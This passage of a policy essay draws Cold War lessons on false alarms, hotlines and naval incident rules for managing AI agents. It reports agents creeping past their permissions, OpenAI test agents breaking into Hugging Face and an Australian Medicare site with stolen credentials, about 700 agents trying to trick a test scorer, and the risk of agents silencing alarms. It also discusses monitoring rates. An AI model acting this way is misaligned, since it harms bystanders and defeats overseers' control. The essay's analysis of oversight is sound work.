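A company can sensibly declare early that it has crossed a threshold in order to prepare its own safeguards. But a rival that threatens to respond at the same threshold needs to see the crossing for itself, and in Anthropic's case it could not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, adds that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

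The better lines are probably either physical, such as the limits on advanced chips that Abecassis prefers, or based on yes-or-no questions. For example, governments could ask whether a named person must approve each large training run before it starts. An inspector could check for a signature much more easily than a percentage, though the signature would mean little if the person approved every run.

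### Small oversteps by AI agents

AI agents can use salami tactics against their owners or against each other. Suppose one shipping company's agent keeps its ships at the berth five minutes beyond their booked time, then ten, then fifteen. A rival company waiting for the berth loses a little each day, but locking the agent out of the port's booking system over ten minutes would look unreasonable. This can happen without anyone at either company planning it, because an agent trying to save time may keep doing what works if no one objects.

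A government can deny that it sent a patrol across a border, but an AI agent's small steps leave a record. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked every action before it happened. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks, but only about 50 a week reached a person.

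Business Today adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. People therefore look at roughly one transcript in every one to two million. That may be enough to catch a flagrant violation, but each step in a salami tactic looks unimportant, and an automated filter is least likely to flag steps like that. Anthropic says the monitoring is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The figures do not show how often it succeeds.

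Asking people to approve each step may not help. The Daily AI Digest reports Anthropic's finding that users of its coding assistant approved 97 percent of the permission requests they saw. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who approves nearly every request is unlikely to notice that the requests have been growing in scope.

A log is most useful for adding up steps that people would otherwise judge one at a time. The monitor should compare an agent's behaviour with its original permissions, because comparing it with last month's behaviour would make each tolerated overstep the new normal. The port could keep a running total of each company's late departures and show it to all of them. A rival that would never have objected to a ten-minute delay could then object to ten hours of delays in a month.

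Making the steps easier to answer also requires a response that carries little risk or expense for the defender. The United States needed lines in Berlin because it could not respond to a small step there without some risk of a large war. The port can automatically charge for every extra minute, at a rate higher than the minute is worth to the company, and refund the money if a storm caused the delay. In the worked example, this would be like cutting the cost of resisting from 5 to well below 1, so responding to the first step would be worthwhile and the port would not have to guess how many more were coming.

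Charging by the minute also avoids the weakness of a fixed allowance. If the port suspended any agent that ran over by more than an hour a month, a capable agent would soon learn to run over by 59 minutes. But a charge works only for harm that the port can measure and money can repair. If an agent reads one more confidential file than its task requires, no payment can undo that, and if the file belongs to a competitor, the agent's owner may have reason to overlook it. For such actions, the owner needs a fixed limit that blocks the first step, and someone outside the company must be able to see the log.

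## Telling a false alarm from an attack

A country ready to retaliate still has to know whether it is under attack. American and Soviet warning systems both reported attacks that nobody had launched, and officers had only minutes to work out that the reports were wrong. AI agents can act in far less time, but two cases from 2026 show that their victims may need weeks to learn who was responsible.

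### Four false alarms

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, gathered reports from warning satellites and radars and passed its findings to the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. On 9 November 1979, screens at all three showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on the way, according to a later release from the National Security Archive.

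According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack was running as a test on NORAD's computers, and the simulated attack somehow appeared on the live display. This corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander could not say whether a person or a machine was at fault. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

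Soviet land-based missiles would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and the president would have had three to seven of those minutes to decide. Officers checked the display against the sensors that were supposed to be feeding it. The radar sites had detected nothing, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for people to doubt the warning from the start. Six minutes after American forces went on alert, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

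The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more eighteen seconds later. Staff there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, while bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. A little later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine missiles, which could have arrived in much less than 30 minutes.

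Within minutes every command post concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers fit no pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Investigators blamed a faulty 46-cent computer chip.

A famous story about the 1979 alarm may be about the one in 1980. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned that there was no attack. Notes that Brzezinski's military assistant made at the time cast doubt on whether this call happened, and Brzezinski may have confused the two alarms.

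On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the system reported a missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Ground radars could not confirm the launches for several more minutes. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not trust the new satellites and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov was right, but a real surprise strike on the Soviet leadership might also have begun with only a few missiles.

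On 25 January 1995 Russian radar picked up a rocket off the Norwegian coast that was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. On radar it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have reached Russia in about ten minutes. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. They tracked the rocket until they could see that it was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though some specialists doubt that Russia came anywhere near a launch.

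### Safeguards that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Such systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a valve stuck open while an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that nobody can stop a failure from spreading.

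Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*. In a complex system, an extra safeguard is also an extra part that can fail, and the 1980 false alarm came from such a safeguard. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack report, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because their command post did not display the outgoing messages.

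Efforts to deal with the error caused more trouble. The Pentagon's duty officer called senior officers into a conference to end the incident and assure everyone that there was no threat. But calling a conference at that level was also the signal for the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. Three days later, engineers looking for the fault reproduced the error by running the computers as they had been on 3 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the information was almost identical to the first alarm's, but that nobody convened a senior conference this time.

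Sagan also doubts that the organisations learn much from such episodes. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979 test data reached the live system again. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for one. It got an off-site test centre only after the alarms of 1979 and 1980, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

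Hart and Goldwater were more optimistic, writing that the "total system worked properly" because people caught the machines' errors. Defense Secretary Harold Brown likewise assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Sagan counters that the same errors could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, so no quiet period can refute it. It can also make extra safeguards seem less useful than they are. Strategic Air Command received some data directly from the satellites and radars as well as through NORAD, and this duplication exposed the errors of 1980. A check should probably use separate equipment and be unable to create an alarm itself. NORAD's repair met the second condition, because the new filler message reported only the state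 of the line and contained no missile numbers. But false reports of other kinds continued, according to GAO's 1985 report to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

### How far to believe an alarm

How believable an alarm is depends partly on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Let *q* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the share of attacks that set off the alarm, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm means an attack as

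*dq* / (*dq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Suppose a warning system catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that in peacetime the chance of an attack is one in 100,000 each day. In ten million days there would be 100 attacks, 99 of which would set off the alarm, and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of alarms would be real. If a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to one in 100, about 91 percent of alarms would be real.

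A second sensor with the same error rates, failing independently of the first, makes a large difference.

| | One sensor, no other evidence | Both sensors report an attack | One reports an attack, the other nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peacetime** (daily chance 1 in 100,000) | 1% | 91% | 0.01% |
| **Crisis** (daily chance 1 in 100) | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

In 1979 and 1980, officers faced the situation at the top right. One source reported an attack and the others reported nothing, so the officers could safely dismiss the alarm. In a crisis, there would still be a 9 percent chance of an attack if the second sensor detected nothing, and no government would ignore that. This supports Sagan's point about political tension.

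A second sensor adds much less if it sometimes fails for the same reason as the first. Suppose one in every 100 false alarms comes from a flaw that both sensors share. Over ten million days, that flaw would produce about 100 false alarms on both sensors at once, in addition to the ten or so that would occur by coincidence. Both sensors would also report about 98 real attacks. When both sounded, the chance of an attack would therefore be 47 percent, compared with 91 percent without the shared flaw. If the flaw caused one in ten false alarms, the chance would be 9 percent.

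The real American system gave false alarms on more than one day in 1,000. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences that NORAD and the other command posts held about possible threats to North America in the eighteen months to June 1980, or about one every four days. Four of these incidents led to a conference of more senior officials, and none was an attack.

RAND recognised in its plan for the bombers that a weak warning can still justify a small, easily reversed step, such as starting the engines. Launching missiles would be reckless even with a 91 percent chance that the attack was real, because about one launch in eleven would start a nuclear war by mistake.

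### The dispute over Able Archer

Governments have to estimate the chance of an attack before any alarm sounds, and they can get this estimate badly wrong. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union was already looking for signs of a surprise attack. Its leader, Yuri Andropov, had been head of the KGB in 1981, when he told his officers in a speech that their main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018).

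An order not to miss anything encourages false alarms. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said his colleagues abroad dutifully reported signs of war that they themselves did not believe. Leaders in Moscow who took each report as fresh evidence would have grown more worried than the facts justified.

An American intelligence advisory board later decided that the danger had been real. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015) quotes the board as saying that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* lists some of the evidence, including higher readiness across the Soviet forces and a suspension of air traffic. Soviet documents the Archive published in 2018 show that senior officials feared the West would use the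 exercise as cover for a first strike, though only "to varying degrees".

Others think the danger has been exaggerated. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that its intelligence services knew Able Archer was an exercise and that the military response was limited.

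The Soviet alert is weak evidence that Soviet leaders expected war, because a government that thought an attack only 1 percent likely would still have had good reason to raise its readiness. But the alert could still have alarmed the Americans. Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and chose not to recommend a matching alert. If American forces had gone on alert, Soviet observers would probably have taken this as confirmation of their fears, even though the Americans would only have been reacting to the Soviet alert.

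### When machines react to machines

Even the shortest Cold War warnings left time for a telephone call. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* gives the Soviet warning time as 15 to 30 minutes for an attack from the United States, and the flight time of a Pershing II as little as eight minutes. Two programs exchanging ten messages a second could send 18,000 in half an hour.

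Automated trading at such speed has already disrupted financial markets. On 6 May 2010, an American investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, high-speed traders' programs then began passing the contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, and prices fell steeply.

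At 2:45:28 that afternoon, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. Five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate, but the pause may have helped by interrupting the programs' reactions to each other and giving buyers time to place orders. Prices might also have recovered without it.

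It also covered only one market. Some shares kept falling for several minutes, and a few sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the trades made at the most absurd prices, but a mistaken missile launch could not have been cancelled afterwards.

### Finding out who attacked

A satellite that detects a missile also sees where it took off, but the victim of an AI agent sees only the accounts and computers that the agent used. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, neither the victim nor the agents' owner knew at first who was responsible. The technical report by OpenAI, whose agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, gives the following dates:

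- **27 June:** A monitoring tool reports unusual network activity. Staff trace it to agents that are using a file-sharing service as a message board, and advise that the test can continue.
- **5 July:** The service has broken down under the agents' heavy use. Staff discover that someone has taken over its administrator controls, and they take it offline. Testing resumes two days later.
- **11–13 July:** Agents that have found a new way onto the internet break into Hugging Face.
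- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are safe.
- **20 July:** After a separate alarm the day before, OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords among files that its agents have stored. Hugging Face recognises two of them from its own investigation.

iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI noticed the attack only after it was over and the FBI knew about it.

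The agents had used passwords they found in a public dataset, kept stolen files in an account belonging to another company's customer, and sent some of their traffic through a customer of a third company. If Hugging Face had automatically retaliated against the sources it could see, it would have hit bystanders. Accusing OpenAI and asking for an explanation in the first few days would also have gained it nothing, because OpenAI could have denied involvement in good faith, whereas Soviet leaders could usually be expected to know whether they had launched a missile.

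Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. An agent that has access to an alarm might be able to silence it, so a company should not treat such an alarm as independent of the agents it monitors.

Once investigators knew whose agents were responsible, they learned far more about the motive than any Cold War government could have learned about a rival's. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Around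 700 agents had joined the attack, mostly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face could see none of this, and the investigators saw it only because OpenAI chose to share it.

An intrusion in Australia took much longer to come to light. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It did not notify the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, and then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*,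 OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

Cases like these also make it difficult to estimate, before an alarm sounds, how likely an attack is. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that the company has not disclosed how often its models have gained unauthorised internet access or acted outside their permitted limits. Without such figures, an outsider who sees something suspicious cannot judge whether an escaped agent is a likely explanation. A government would also have to ask whether a foreign agent was acting on orders, possibly through the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September.

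### What a delay costs

Agents that may misread each other need some way to slow down before they do serious harm. Suppose one shipping company's agent mistakes a network fault for sabotage and cancels $100 worth of its rival's bookings. The rival's agent retaliates, and each response is 10 percent larger than the cancellation before it. The 60th response cancels about $30,000 worth of bookings. The port could intervene in three ways.

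| Measure | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The port blocks all cancellations for ten minutes when their number jumps | Companies with no part in the dispute have to wait too |
| Rate limit | Each company can make one retaliatory cancellation an hour | A company under real attack responds slowly |
| Human confirmation | A person must approve any cancellation above $1,000 | Staff time, and tired or careless approvals |

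A pause works best when it binds everyone, as the one in Chicago did. If only one company's agent stops, its rival can use the time to do more damage. But a company could abuse a shared pause by triggering it deliberately to block a cancellation its rival was entitled to make. The port could discourage this by charging whoever caused the jump.

A **rate limit** would slow the dispute without ending it. The 60 responses would take a minute at one a second, but two and a half days at one an hour, and someone would probably notice before then. The limit has to apply to the whole company, because 700 agents that each stayed within their own limit could still do a lot of harm together. Unusual volume is also a warning, as OpenAI's staff found when the file-sharing service broke down.

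**Human confirmation** is the slowest of the three, and it helps only if the person can see something other than the agent's own report. The officers of 1980 could look at data straight from the radars. A manager who reads only the agent's summary shares any mistake in it, so their check adds little more than a second sensor with the same flaw. A company whose agents raised 10,000 alarms a day would also need about 104 people working eight-hour shifts to check them, at five minutes each. If the company first required a second, independent signal that was wrong once in 1,000 times, only about ten false alarms a day would reach those people.

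People also overreact to some alarms and underreact to others. In 1962, one officer's objection may have stopped the Soviet submarine B-59 from firing a nuclear torpedo. The OpenAI staff who looked into the alarm of 27 June let the test go on, perhaps because they were so used to odd behaviour in cybersecurity tests that it didn't worry them.

How long the agent should wait depends on the action. It could save its records, change its passwords and switch to a backup system on the slightest suspicion, much as bomber crews started their engines. It could make small, reversible cancellations under a rate limit, while a person with independent evidence decides on anything that would do lasting harm. Each company should also tell the other in advance which precautions its agent takes automatically, so that the other's agent does not mistake them for preparations to attack.

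## Agreeing on channels and rules before a crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick private way to write to each other. On 26 October the Soviet foreign ministry handed the American embassy in Moscow a long letter from Khrushchev, and the full translation took about twelve hours to reach Washington. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, sent his coded reports by Western Union, which collected them by bicycle messenger. On 28 October an announcer on Moscow radio read out Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles, because a broadcast would arrive sooner than a letter.

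A government cannot set up crisis channels and rules alone, and its rival is more likely to cooperate in a quiet year than during a confrontation. In the decade after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for urgent messages and agreed on rules for how their ships should behave near each other.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva that created a direct link "for use in time of emergency". Each promised to keep its end working and to ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of any message it received. An annex specified a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The link opened on 30 August.

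The hotline carried text, although films and cartoons show it as a red telephone. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and each side translated the messages it received. Speech would have been faster, but each leader would have depended on a live interpreter and might have said something in anger. With text, several advisers could read the same words and think before answering.

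The annex also dealt with forgery. Each government prepared tapes of random characters for encoding its messages and delivered matching tapes to the other's capital through its embassy. A message that made sense when decoded had almost certainly come from someone who held the right tape. Because the cable was easy to break (a Finnish farmer once cut it with his plough), operators tested the line every hour with passages of literature and other harmless texts.

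The link's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Kosygin and President Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson used the link to explain that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to help it. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but not their purpose, so the message could prevent a misunderstanding. Two days later Kosygin warned that unless Israel halted its advance, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military". An American adviser checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military", which would have been hard to do with a remark on the telephone. Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria and pressed Israel to stop, and the fighting ended that day.

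During the next Arab-Israeli war, in October 1973, Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. But he sent his most alarming message, a threat that Soviet forces might act alone, through Dobrynin the next evening. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces. Having a hotline evidently did not oblige leaders to use it or stop them from making threats.

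Later agreements made the link harder to break and let it carry more. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which entered service in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines to send maps, and in 2008 they installed a computer link. In 2013 they also agreed to ask each other about cyberattacks through offices first set up to exchange notices about missiles.

An agreement signed on the same day as the satellite agreement listed when the United States and the Soviet Union had to contact each other. Each had to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. An officer could check an incident against the list instead of deciding from scratch whether to contact Moscow.

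### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s following each other, and captains sometimes deliberately cut across each other's bows. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past the carrier *Essex*. A captain who saw another ship's guns turn towards him could not know whether the gunners were practising or preparing to fire.

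John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, signed an agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It requires ships operating near each other to "remain well clear to avoid risk of collision", and ships watching others to keep a distance that does not endanger the ships they are watching. Ships must use recognised signals to show what they are doing, and the navies later added a short table of coded signals. Ships may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights on its bridge. Aircraft may not simulate attacks either, or perform aerobatics over ships.

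Each navy must also broadcast a warning, normally three to five days ahead, of any planned activity on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, the navies exchange information through the naval attachés stationed at their embassies. The navies also meet every year to review how the agreement is working. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to protect civilian ships as well.

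The figures usually quoted, which come from the American side, are more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year after the agreement took effect. They are rough, since each navy decided for itself what to count.

The agreement may not be the only reason incidents fell. Relations were improving in 1972 for other reasons. The American navy also shrank from about 930 ships in 1968 to about 530 in 1978. If encounters fell in proportion, that alone could have reduced 100 incidents to 57. But the Soviet navy was spending far more time on distant oceans than before, which should have led to more encounters. Incidents also stayed well below their old level in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad. The agreement probably helped, but nobody can say how much.

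The agreement did not stop all collisions. In 1984 a submerged Soviet submarine ran into the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, and the agreement barely covered submerged submarines. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in the Black Sea. The Americans had entered waters that the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right of passage that Moscow denied. Better signals would not have helped in the Black Sea case, because each side understood what the other was doing.

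The agreement lasted partly because it covered only conduct at sea. It did not limit the number, type or location of either side's weapons, so neither navy gave up anything it needed in a war. Naval officers ran the yearly meetings and could discuss ship handling without settling who was right about Afghanistan or Berlin. In 1985 the two governments postponed the meeting after a Soviet sentry shot an American officer in East Germany, but they held it later that year.

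The agreement was also reciprocal. Each navy regularly shadowed the other, so a captain who broke the rules could expect the same treatment. Compliance was easy to check without inspectors because both crews were present at every incident and usually had cameras.

### Calls that nobody answered

In 1998 the United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement, which at first provided for meetings but added no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent about twelve hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to him.

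The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but it did not ensure that they would talk in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's Chinese counterpart declined his call. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* recounts that Beijing had already suspended a hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little. The maritime meetings also stopped in August 2022 and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

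Refusing to answer can be a protest. American officials also report a more basic Chinese objection, that safety arrangements are like giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. American ships and aircraft operate off the Chinese coast far more often than Chinese ones do off the American coast, so China may think safer encounters mainly help the United States. The Soviet and American navies had a more equal interest in avoiding accidents because both patrolled the world's oceans.

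### The American-Chinese channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that he kept US chip export limits out of the proposal. Like the naval agreement, the proposal therefore had the advantage that neither side had to settle the larger rivalry first.

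*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' announcements of the result side by side, and their wording is nearly identical. The governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November, and "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses "SI", for superintelligence, where the Chinese text uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it. The difference seems harmless as long as both governments mean all AI, but someone could later claim that an accident with an ordinary model was not an SI incident.

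The texts leave out almost everything an officer on duty would need to know. The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent thought each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

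Specialists have suggested which incidents a channel between the two countries might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants any incident that affects nuclear command to reach both leaders quickly.

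These thresholds would produce very different numbers of alerts. If the foreign websites that OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026 had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have covered the incident, while Chan's might not have. Triolo's lower threshold seems better for preventing a misunderstanding, because the victim of a harmless intrusion does not know at first that it is harmless. A document from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, warns that rivals could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

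A government also cannot report incidents it does not know about. Triolo thinks both countries would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents at home. That could be difficult in China, where companies are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", Chan says in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). The same article describes how agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent sought information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended" browsing by some of the agents but said it had found no deliberate targeting.

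It is also unclear which officials should answer. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in earlier AI talks, but the Treasury Secretary negotiated this channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

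Trump and Xi were supposed to work out the details at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. According to the Chinese account it describes, there will be more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the overall relationship. Bessent's account, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, adds the disputed pledge about human control of military decisions. Neither account, as reported, defines an incident, names staff or sets a deadline for replying. It is mildly encouraging that China still held the meeting only days after the United States tightened its chip restrictions, but nobody has yet tested the channel in a confrontation.

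The Chinese and US armed forces have been holding talks separate from the AI channel. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI channel among the September summit's eight outcomes, and separately mentions a plan for a memorandum on military crisis communication. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and prevention, including ways to exchange information quickly. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. UA.News calls this their working group's first meeting, but Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth, which is more likely to be right because the group had already met in 2020. Naval officers from both countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. These military contacts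 do not mean that the AI channel is working.

### An incident agreement for AI agents

The Cold War agreements suggest what the two shipping companies could settle before their agents have a serious dispute.

| Question | Cold War practice | A rule for the companies |
|---|---|---|
| What is an incident? | A collision, damage or other incident at sea; an unidentified object on a warning system | An agent enters the other company's systems without permission, cancels its bookings without a stated reason, or escapes its owner's control |
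| Is the message genuine? | Coding tapes, delivered by embassies | Digital signatures, with keys that the agents cannot use |
| Who answers? | Naval attachés; for the hotline, the head of government | A named manager on duty, with authority to stop the agents |
| How soon? | "Prompt delivery", with no deadline for a reply | An automatic receipt at once, a person within 15 minutes, a first written account within a day |
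| What looks like an attack? | Aiming weapons at a passing ship | Trying the other company's passwords, scanning its systems for weaknesses, or rehearsing mass cancellations on the live booking system |
| When do the parties review the rules? | Every year | Every year, with a test of each new version of an agent in between |

The definition of an incident has to exclude most mistakes. Anthropic's monitor, described earlier, blocked more than 21,000 actions by the company's own agents in a single month. If each counted as an incident, a rival would receive about 700 notices a day and would soon stop reading them. The companies could instead require a notice whenever an agent has affected something outside its owner's systems. The sender should not wait until it knows the cause, because an investigation can take weeks. It could first report what happened and say that the cause is still unknown.

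Keeping someone on duty at all hours takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and an employee might work 40 of them. Backup contacts are cheaper. If each of three managers is unreachable 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three will be unreachable for one call in a thousand. This calculation fails if someone has told them all not to answer, as may have happened in China.

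The agreement therefore needs a rule for silence. If nobody at the accused company replies within 15 minutes, the port could stop that company's agent from cancelling anyone else's bookings until somebody does. The company can avoid this by answering, so a rival gains little by sending false alerts. States have nobody like the port to impose such a rule. They could at least agree in advance that silence does not mean guilt, though a frightened government might not believe it.

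Banning conduct that looks like an attack is useful because nobody has to prove a motive. Aiming a gun at a passing ship broke the naval agreement whether or not the gunner meant to fire. Similarly, an agent that tried 10,000 passwords on its rival's account would break such a ban even if its owner were only running a test. Owners could run these tests on a copy of the booking system, and give a few days' notice of any test that had to use the real one.

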